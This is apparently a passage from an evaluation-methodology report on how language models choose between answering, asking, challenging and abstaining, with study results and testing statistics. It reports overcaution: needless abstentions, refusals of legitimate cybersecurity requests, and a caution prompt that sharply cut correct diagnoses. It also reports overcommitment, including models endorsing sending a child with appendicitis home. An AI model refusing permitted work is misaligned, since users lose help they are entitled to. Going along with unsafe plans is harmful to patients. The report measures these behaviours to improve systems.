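Wagner tested whether answer confidence can distinguish these situations in real models. The questions came from SelfAware, which mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no determinate answer, many of them philosophical. Four models answered 150 questions of each kind, and a fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 120 of each. Wagner then sorted the items into three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

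Wagner calculated confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to the words of its answer and from its uncertainty about the first word, not from anything the model stated. A simple classifier learned to combine the two measures, once to separate right answers from wrong ones and once to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The last two columns below show the difference in average confidence between the two groups in each case, in standard deviations.

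| Model | AUROC, right or wrong | AUROC, answerable or not | Right minus wrong | Wrong minus unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.00 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.93 | −0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.82 | −0.16 |

The models were clearly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. But their confidence was almost the same for wrong answers and for answers to unanswerable questions, and three of the models were slightly more confident on the unanswerable questions. A low score could therefore mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that there isn't one. Even the modest AUROC figures for answerability may be partly due to the right answers, which raise the average confidence of the answerable group.

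The models' internal states seemed to contain much more information. A classifier that used them before the reply began separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. To check how much of this came from wording alone, Wagner tested a classifier that used only the words in each question, and it reached 0.87. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and use different vocabulary, so the high figures are weak evidence that the models represent answerability as such.

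If anything, this control makes the result worse for answer confidence, because confidence barely separated two kinds of question that a list of words could mostly separate.

The Reddit questions from CREPE are a fairer test because users of the same forum wrote both the sound questions and those with false premises. Wagner used 500 of each. Wording alone scored 0.59 and the internal states scored 0.69 to 0.73, so some of the internal signal remained. Answer confidence fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. The models were about as fluent when explaining something false as when explaining something true.

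Asking a model directly whether it could answer a SelfAware question worked better than answer confidence in some cases. The AUROC was 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the Qwen models. Asking whether a CREPE question had a false premise gave an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43, worse than guessing, for Qwen2.5-3B. This fits Wagner's finding that prompting models to challenge false premises also made them contest many sound ones.

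Wagner also compared rules for deciding when to answer, with limits of 15% on the share of unanswerable questions answered and 50% on the share of wrong answers given. For Llama, a threshold on answer confidence let through 5 of the 16 right answers in the final test. Separate thresholds on answer confidence and the internal answerability signal let through 12, and a single score combining the two signals let through 13. So a single score can be used to choose between answering and withholding, provided it uses information about the question as well as the answer. But it can't show whether a model that withholds an answer should ask, challenge or abstain.

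All five models are small, and they got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right. The figures for separating right answers from wrong ones are therefore imprecise. For Qwen2.5-14B, the 95% interval runs from 0.51 to 0.76. Wagner doesn't claim that the pattern holds for much larger models, which may be better at assessing themselves.

### A test where confidence turned questions into abstentions

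Unlu's 32-item Support-State Triage Audit had a model choose among several ways of withholding an answer, which Wagner's models never had to do. The audit's four actions are to answer, clarify, request support and abstain. Of this report's four actions, Ask is the closest to both clarifying and requesting support, since the user can supply what is missing.

Unlu compared four prompts. The first, the direct prompt, was an ordinary instruction to be helpful. The second listed the four actions and required the model to pick one. The third added a 0-to-100 rating of the model's confidence that it could complete the request now. The fourth replaced the rating with a checklist of whether the user's intent, the tools, the evidence and the time were sufficient. Unlu then removed one option at a time from the checklist prompt, along with its matching question.

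| Prompt | Accuracy | Overcommitment | Right action on the 24 items not calling for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 59.4% | 41.7% | 11 |
| List of actions | 93.8% | 8.3% | 22 |
| List and confidence rating | 68.8% | 0% | 14 |
| List and checklist | 93.8% | 8.3% | 22 |
| Checklist, no option to request support | 68.8% | 8.3% | 14 |
| Checklist, no option to abstain | 71.9% | 37.5% | 15 |

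With the direct prompt, the model handled all eight answerable requests correctly but asked for clarification on only one of the eight that needed it. The confidence rating stopped it from answering when it shouldn't, but of the 16 items where it should have clarified or requested support, it did so on only 6 and abstained on the other 10. Unlu reports that the model typically rated its confidence at 50 or below on these items. The low ratings indicated that something was wrong but could not identify the problem.

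Unlu concludes that models need a list of actions more than they need a confidence score. But the experiment compared the list alone with the same list plus a confidence rating. Adding the rating lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 68.8%, perhaps because the model treated low confidence as a reason to abstain.

The rating prevented the last two unwarranted answers. If every other error scores −1, the two prompts have equal utility when an unwarranted answer scores −9. With a smaller penalty for unwarranted answers, the plain list scores higher.

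The tests with a missing option show what the model did when it couldn't take the right action. Without the option to request support, it abstained on all eight items that called for requesting support, as described earlier. Without the option to abstain, it answered all eight items that called for abstention, although it could still have clarified or requested support. A product that gives a model no acceptable way to decline may therefore cause overcommitment that a better confidence score wouldn't fix.

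These results don't show that each question in the checklist is necessary, although Unlu also takes them as proof of it, because the plain list of actions did just as well without a checklist. Removing the options is enough to explain the losses.

The lack of a Challenge category also affected one of the two errors under the full checklist prompt. The model corrected a false premise on an item that called for abstention, and the scoring counted this as overcommitment. With a Challenge column, the response would count as a wrong deferral, or as the right action if the labelling rule put false premises first. Either way, the overcommitment rate would be 4.2% instead of 8.3%.

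The audit tested only one model, and that model could see the gold labels, so Unlu treats the results for the structured prompts as an upper bound. Unlu also wrote the items, set the labels and checked them alone, and even a perfect row of eight items is compatible with a true recall of 68%. The visible labels can't easily explain why the confidence prompt did badly, but a model that can see what a test is about may also produce the pattern the test was designed to detect.

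The direct prompt's results also depend on a phrase search. The search checked for abstentions first and treated "I cannot" as a sign of one, so it would have counted "I cannot tell whether you mean gross or net revenue" as an abstention. The other prompts had the model name its action, so their results aren't fully comparable with the direct prompt's.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

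A well-calibrated score is also of little use if it doesn't affect what the model does. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose a stated number of points, up to 100. The models also stated their confidence. At a penalty of 10, a model should abstain unless it is at least 91% confident, and at a penalty of 100 the threshold rises to 99%.

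The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The models rarely abstained at any penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed across penalties. The table shows the four best-calibrated models on GPQA Diamond, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Utility is divided by one plus the penalty to keep it between −1 and 1.

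| Model | ECE | Decisions that fit the model's stated confidence | Utility of its own decisions | Utility with an outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.066 | 42.0% | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.070 | 16.0% | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.089 | 16.0% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.089 | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |

GPT-5 nano's average confidence was 67.5%, so at these penalties it should have abstained on nearly every question, but it answered nearly all of them. For the last column, Wang and colleagues themselves applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence. This removed the losses, but the result was only about as good as never answering.

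Humanity's Last Exam is weaker evidence for the same point, although the losses there were larger. Acting on their confidence would have helped the models, but they were so overconfident (ECE of 0.47 to 0.85) that all ten still scored below zero with the outside threshold.

Wang and colleagues told the models to "provide your best answer", which may explain part of the result. They then added an instruction to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low. The models' behaviour barely changed, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer.

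Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that a prompt's wording can affect how often models abstain far more than the stakes do. Moon used the scoring rule from the later version of Kalai and colleagues' work, under which an abstention earns $t$, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so a model should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds $t$. Twelve versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answered 500 short factual questions. Some prompts included a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

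| Prompt | No scoring rule | $t$ = 50% | $t$ = 75% | $t$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding one line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstention barely changed with the line and fell slightly without it. An evaluator who tested the line at only one threshold might have concluded that the models were following a strict rule.

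Constant abstention can be consistent with the rule, because a model that believes nearly all its answers are less than 50% likely to be right should abstain at every threshold in the table. But without the added line, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40.1% for one version.

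Moon also removed the need for a model to judge its own confidence. The prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means the threshold made no difference and 1 means the model followed the rule exactly, the average was 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. When they had to rely on their own judgement and the prompt included the line about abstaining, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

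Larger models may do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a system that never answers.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30% and 31% at 50%, although it should answer more at a lower threshold. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose. But when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, this version answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from about 5%.

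The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, converted the result into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded $t$, so a higher threshold can never release more answers. At a threshold of 50%, this method released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. The prompt with the added line produced answers to 7%. The outside threshold scored clearly higher at 50%, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of.

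The method also depends on new questions resembling those used to calibrate it. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known subjects, it released 29% of the answers at a threshold of 75% and scored below a system that never answers. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious. The same score from the same model corresponded to a different chance of being right in each dataset.

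## Testing a change and setting pass marks

A new prompt, a new model or another round of training can reduce one kind of error and increase another. Suppose the invented systems A and B are the same product before and after a change of prompt. Accuracy stays at 65%, but unwarranted answers fall from 115 to 16, while needless deferrals rise from 4 to 38 and wrong deferrals from 21 to 86.

An evaluator can judge a change in four steps:

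1. Fix the items, their gold actions and the rules for classifying replies before running either version.
2. Run both versions on the same items with the same settings.
3. Fill in a matrix for each version, using a judge that doesn't know which version wrote a reply.
4. Within each gold row, tabulate the old action against the new one.

The last step adds information because two matrices don't show which items changed. A asks on 50 of the 100 Ask items and B asks on 54. B might have gained four items and lost none, or gained 50 and lost 46. The invented table below shows one possibility that fits both matrices.

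| Ask items: A's action / B's action | Answer | Ask | Challenge | Abstain | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 5 | 10 | 2 | 28 | 45 |
| Ask | 1 | 43 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Challenge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Abstain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B's total | 6 | 54 | 4 | 36 | 100 |

Of the 45 requests that A answered without the missing detail, B asked about only 10 and abstained on 28. B also did not ask on 7 items where A had.

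### McNemar's test for one cell

McNemar's test can show whether a change in one cell is larger than chance would produce. Let $b$ be the number of items that were in the cell only before the change, and $c$ the number that are in it only afterwards. Items that were in the cell both times, or neither time, carry no information about a difference. The statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

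and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The statistic is 37.1 for Ask items that got an answer ($b = 40$, $c = 1$), but only 0.9 for Ask items that got a question ($b = 7$, $c = 11$). The new prompt clearly reduced unwarranted answers in this row, but there is no good evidence that it made the system better at asking. The test would give exactly zero for overall accuracy, because as many items became right as became wrong.

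Some studies, such as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subtract 1 from the gap between $b$ and $c$ before squaring it, which makes the test slightly stricter. When few items changed, an exact version based on coin flips, like the one for Bowker's test, is better. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses this exact version. If every changed item moved in the same direction, five items would give a p-value of 0.0625 and six would give 0.031. A cell therefore needs at least six changed items to reach significance at the 5% level with this test.

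Testing both versions on the same items also reduces the number of items needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that a formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as McNemar's test. The saving depends on how often the two versions agree. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) lists this agreement, the number of items and the size of the difference among the factors that determine the test's power. For three or more prompts, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) first applied Cochran's Q to test for any difference among them, then used McNemar's test for each pair.

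Models can also reply differently to the same request between runs. Before attributing a change to the new prompt (B), the evaluator should run the old prompt (A) twice and tabulate the two runs against each other. If 15 Ask items change action between the two runs of A, a similar number of changes between A and B is weak evidence that the new prompt had an effect.

### A safety prompt for medical questions

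In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models with and without a prompt that encouraged caution. Premature closure is a medical term for settling on a diagnosis without enough information.

They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which comes from African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half of the questions in each set and mixed those questions with the intact ones. The ordinary prompt already allowed the model to abstain. The safety prompt added an instruction to abstain unless the model was highly confident that an option was clearly correct, because "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess."

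The table shows how often the models chose an option when none was correct.

| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |

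The prompt helped every model, but Claude still chose a wrong option about two thirds of the time. Grok 3 improved the most, by 46 points on MedQA, but it also lost accuracy on the intact questions. The other four models lost an average of 1.0 point on those questions. Without the results on the intact questions, Grok 3 would look like the prompt's greatest success.

In this format, a model may decline because it doesn't know the answer or because it has noticed that all the options are wrong, which is closer to a challenge. The results therefore show that overcommitment fell, but not which kind of deferral replaced it.

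Handler and colleagues also used 861 conversations from HealthBench, for which doctors had written scoring criteria. With the ordinary prompt, premature closure varied widely by type of case:

- When details were missing but nothing suggested danger, the models answered without seeking clarification in 73.2% to 96.1% of cases.
- When details were missing and the case might be urgent, the models gave advice without suitable escalation, such as sending the patient to emergency care, in 5.0% to 35.8%.
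- When there was enough information, they asked for clarification or escalated in only 3.5% of cases on average, with either prompt.

The models were much more careful when a question contained signs of danger. With the safety prompt, Grok 3's rate of premature closure on the urgent cases fell from 19.6% to 6.1%, and Claude's fell from 12.3% to 4.5%. Across all 861 questions, the prompt reduced premature closure by only 4.2 to 7.9 percentage points.

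The overall rates don't show where the errors are. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, at 20.7%, but about three quarters of its errors came from the cases without signs of danger, which make up a fifth of the questions. The rate also includes 250 questions with enough information to answer, where answering directly was correct and never counted as premature closure. A test with more of those questions would give a lower rate for the same behaviour.

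The ordinary prompt for these conversations called for a "clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which may have discouraged questions. A product with a more neutral prompt might start from a lower rate and gain less.

On 191 queries that doctors wrote to provoke unsafe answers, the safety prompt reduced premature closure from 59–91% to 51–82%. One query described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home on antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude went along with the plan under both prompts. The right action was Challenge, because the request assumed the child could safely go home.

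GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the open-ended replies. They agreed fairly well on premature closure (kappa 0.685), but both were also among the models tested, and the main results use GPT-5.4's labels. The multiple-choice results are more reliable because they need no judge.

### Results from newer models

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, ran a similar comparison on four models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8). The new prompt told them to list the available and missing evidence, and to avoid a definite diagnosis if the information was insufficient. An earlier analysis had used largely different items for the two prompts, so Afrasyab replaced it with one where each model answered the same 300 items under both.

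A judge labelled 49.3% of replies under the standard prompt as unsafely overconfident, compared with 24.7% under the new one. In 348 of the 1,200 pairs, the reply changed from unsafe to safe, and in 52 it changed from safe to unsafe, which gives a McNemar statistic of 219. The pairs aren't fully independent, because four models answered each item, but an analysis that allowed for this also found a large improvement.

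On 330 pairs of replies to cases with complete information, the prompt lowered correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. No model's loss was close to this 30-point average. GPT-5.5 lost 2 points, Claude 7, Grok 10 and Gemini 58. The unweighted average of these losses is about 19 points, so Gemini must have supplied between 42% and 50% of the pairs to bring the overall drop to 30.

The size of the safety gain also depended on the judge. GPT-5.4 nano's labels gave a reduction of 24.7 points, but Claude Sonnet 5's labels for the same replies gave 13.1. Three doctors then reviewed samples of the replies without knowing the prompt or the judges' labels. In one sample, GPT-5.4 nano had flagged all six replies that most of the doctors considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. Afrasyab's company funded the work, and the accuracy figures are based on a single automatic judge.

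A judge can also be too lenient. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overcommitted, while models from three other companies rated 30% of them that way on average. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient toward every model. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent doctors. A team therefore can't assume which way a judge will err, and needs people to check some replies under both versions.

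The same study removed the correct option from 100 MedQA questions and added the option "None of the other answers is correct". The models still chose a wrong option in 6% to 18% of cases, far less often than in Handler and colleagues' test. Newer models may have improved, but a listed option is also easier to choose than a separate way to abstain.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, show how much a prompt's wording can matter. They removed the correct option from 1,118 maths questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5 still chose an option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7%. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of this, because the rates were still 10.2% and 19.4% on questions that each model had solved in every earlier run. On the questions it had solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt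 mentioned only the penalty, and 9.1% when it also said to abstain if no option was valid. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference. Models built to choose from a list have similar trouble. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, tested 23 models without visible reasoning and found that most had limited ability to recognise when the correct answer was missing.

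OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely a model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both. Anthropic found that in some cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Reporting both error rates is just as useful for these tests, even though refusing a harmful request isn't one of the four actions.

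A single hallucination rate doesn't show what a model does when it doesn't hallucinate. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with Astra, but right answers, useful questions or needless abstentions could have replaced the lost hallucinations.

OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with those in the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. It also corrected Astra's HealthBench values 19 days after publishing them, because the evaluation had been misconfigured. Teams should therefore rerun the old version alongside the new one rather than copy its score from an old report.

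### Separate measures for a training method

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and explain what is missing or wrong. The paper reported six measures on a test of about 2,900 questions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, answerable questions | 48.8% | 57.2% |
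| "I don't know", answerable questions | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Right answers among the answerable questions it attempted | 60.1% | 71.9% |
| "I don't know", unanswerable questions | 9.4% | 68.1% |
| "I don't know" with a correct explanation, unanswerable questions | 0.6% | 55.1% |
| Correct explanations among those refusals | 6.4% | 80.9% |

The third and sixth measures can be calculated from the others. For example, the model attempted 79.6% of the answerable questions and answered 57.2% of all answerable questions correctly, so 71.9% of its attempts were correct. These two measures are still convenient because they show how reliable the model's answers and explanations are when it gives them.

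Training greatly reduced unwarranted answers, with only a small rise in needless refusals. Wrong answers to answerable questions also fell, from 32.4% to 22.4%. Putting five worked examples in the original model's prompt achieved much of the change without training. With those examples, the model said "I don't know" to 59.2% of unanswerable questions and explained 44.4% correctly. Compared with that version, training raised these figures by 8.9 and 10.7 points respectively, and the share of right answers from 50.4% to 57.2%.

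Other versions show why a developer needs several measures. During training, Liang and colleagues deducted a point when the model said "I don't know" to an answerable question. A team that tracked only refusals would have chosen a version trained without this penalty, which refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones. If the team had tracked only right answers, it would have chosen a version trained without unanswerable questions, which had the most right answers, at 67.5%, but refused only 4.4% of unanswerable questions.

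The measures don't separate the four actions. Missing details, false premises and unknowable facts are all labelled "unanswerable", and the required reply always starts with "I don't know". The explanation that follows may amount to a question or a challenge, so it would help to count questions and challenges separately. Liang and colleagues also relied on a model, o4-mini, to judge the explanations.

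### Pass marks for each row

A pass mark is the highest error rate a version can have and still be released. Under a single utility score, good replies in one row can make up for dangerous answers in another. A separate pass mark for each row prevents this.

The people responsible for the consequences should set the pass marks, with advice from those who understand the harm. For the dog's dose, whoever runs the service should set them with advice from a vet. The team that trained the model can estimate what is achievable, but it has an interest in a mark that its model will pass. Everyone should agree on the marks before seeing the results. In the missing-information study, Afrasyab reports error rates without grading them because there was no agreed threshold.

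Each row needs a limit on the errors that matter there. A system that always abstains would pass if the only limit were on overcommitment, so the Answer row needs a limit on over-deferral, and the Ask and Challenge rows also need a minimum recall.

A low observed rate isn't enough to show that the true rate is below the mark. If a system fails on 5% of such requests, the chance of no failures among $n$ independent items is $0.95^n$. This first drops below 5% at 59 items, so 59 items with no failure show a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the evaluator allows some failures, the test has to be larger:

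| Failures allowed | Items to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The smallest test also rejects many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 2% would complete 59 items without a failure only 30% of the time. With 181 items and up to four failures allowed, it would pass 70% of the time, and a pass would still show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

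Suppose the team wants the rate of unwarranted answers to be below 10% in the Ask, Challenge and Abstain rows, and the over-deferral rate to be below 10% in the Answer row. If each row has 100 items, the team can allow at most four failures per row.

| Gold row | A's failures | B's failures | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 4 | 38 | Fails |
| Ask | 45 | 6 | Not shown to be below 10% |
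| Challenge | 40 | 6 | Not shown to be below 10% |
| Abstain | 30 | 4 | Passes |

A passes only the Answer row, and B passes only the Abstain row. B's 6% in the Ask and Challenge rows may be good enough, but we would need more test items to show that.

### Repeated tests and the mix of requests

A team that keeps testing new versions will eventually pass by luck. If 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 5% and each faces 59 fresh items, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 63%. Reusing the same items can be worse, because the team may adjust the prompt until it handles those items. Using one set of items during development and another for the final test is safer. Once the team has used the final set to choose between versions, it needs new items.

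Testing many cells for a change creates the same risk. If nothing has really changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level will still produce one significant result on average. Holm's method corrects for this. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. In the prompt study, Afrasyab applied it to 13 tests, and every improvement remained significant except the one for cases with complete information. Handler and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, so the small differences they found between models deserve less weight.

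A requirement to pass every row doesn't need this correction, because a system that is unsafe in one row must still pass that row's test. But the requirement also makes it harder for good systems to pass. A system with a 70% chance of passing each of four rows has only about a 24% chance of passing all of them.

Pass marks for rows don't depend on the case mix, but the overall effect on users does. On the equal test, the change from A to B prevents 99 unwarranted answers but adds 34 needless deferrals. At the earlier mix, where 80% of requests call for an answer, for every 1,000 requests the same change prevents 69 unwarranted answers but adds 272 needless deferrals.

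The medical safety prompt also looks different after reweighting. Excluding Grok 3, it reduced wrong choices on questions with no correct option by about 18 points on average and lowered accuracy on intact questions by about 1 point. If avoiding a wrong choice counts as much as losing a right answer, the prompt does more good than harm only when more than about 5% of questions have no correct option. In Handler and colleagues' test, half did. The 5% threshold is rough, because 1 point is two or three questions out of 250. A hospital might also consider a wrong choice much worse than a lost right answer, which would lower the threshold.

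The weights should come from a recent random sample of real requests, labelled by the same rules as the test cases. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its hard test conversations don't represent average traffic. A change can also alter the traffic, for instance if users learn to include details that the system used to ask for.

### A one-page report

The example below uses system B. Each cell contains the count, followed by its share of the row and its share of the column.

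| Gold / predicted | Answer | Ask | Challenge | Abstain | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 62 (62%, 79%) | 8 (8%, 12%) | 2 (2%, 3%) | 28 (28%, 15%) | 100 |
| Ask | 6 (6%, 8%) | 54 (54%, 78%) | 4 (4%, 7%) | 36 (36%, 19%) | 100 |
| Challenge | 6 (6%, 8%) | 5 (5%, 7%) | 52 (52%, 87%) | 37 (37%, 19%) | 100 |
| Abstain | 4 (4%, 5%) | 2 (2%, 3%) | 2 (2%, 3%) | 92 (92%, 48%) | 100 |
| Column total | 78 | 69 | 60 | 193 | 400 |

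| Field | What to report, with B's invented figures |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model, full prompt, settings, date and number of runs for A and B |
| Items | Source, exclusions, and how many items are edits of the same request |
| Labelling rules | Order of the questions that decide the gold action, whose knowledge counts, and agreement between labellers |
| Classifying replies | Rules for mixed replies, the judge's error rates on a hand-checked sample, and the number of unreadable replies |
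| Recall, with 95% Wilson intervals | Answer 62% (52–71%), Ask 54% (44–63%), Challenge 52% (42–62%), Abstain 92% (85–96%) |
| Error rates, with 95% Wilson intervals | Overcommitment 5.3% (3.3–8.5%), over-deferral 38.0% (29–48%), wrong deferral 28.7% (24–34%) |
| Content | Right and wrong answers in the top-left cell, and right and wrong corrections in the Challenge cell |
| Change from A | Items that entered and left each important cell, such as 1 and 40 for unwarranted answers in the Ask row (McNemar statistic 37.1) |
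| Pass marks | Who set them and when, the limit for each row, and the result |
| Case mix | Test: 25% each. In use: 80% Answer, 10% Ask, 5% Challenge, 5% Abstain, with the date and size of the sample |
| Single score, if any | Accuracy 65% on the test and 62.2% at the mix in use, against 25% and 80% for a system that always answers |
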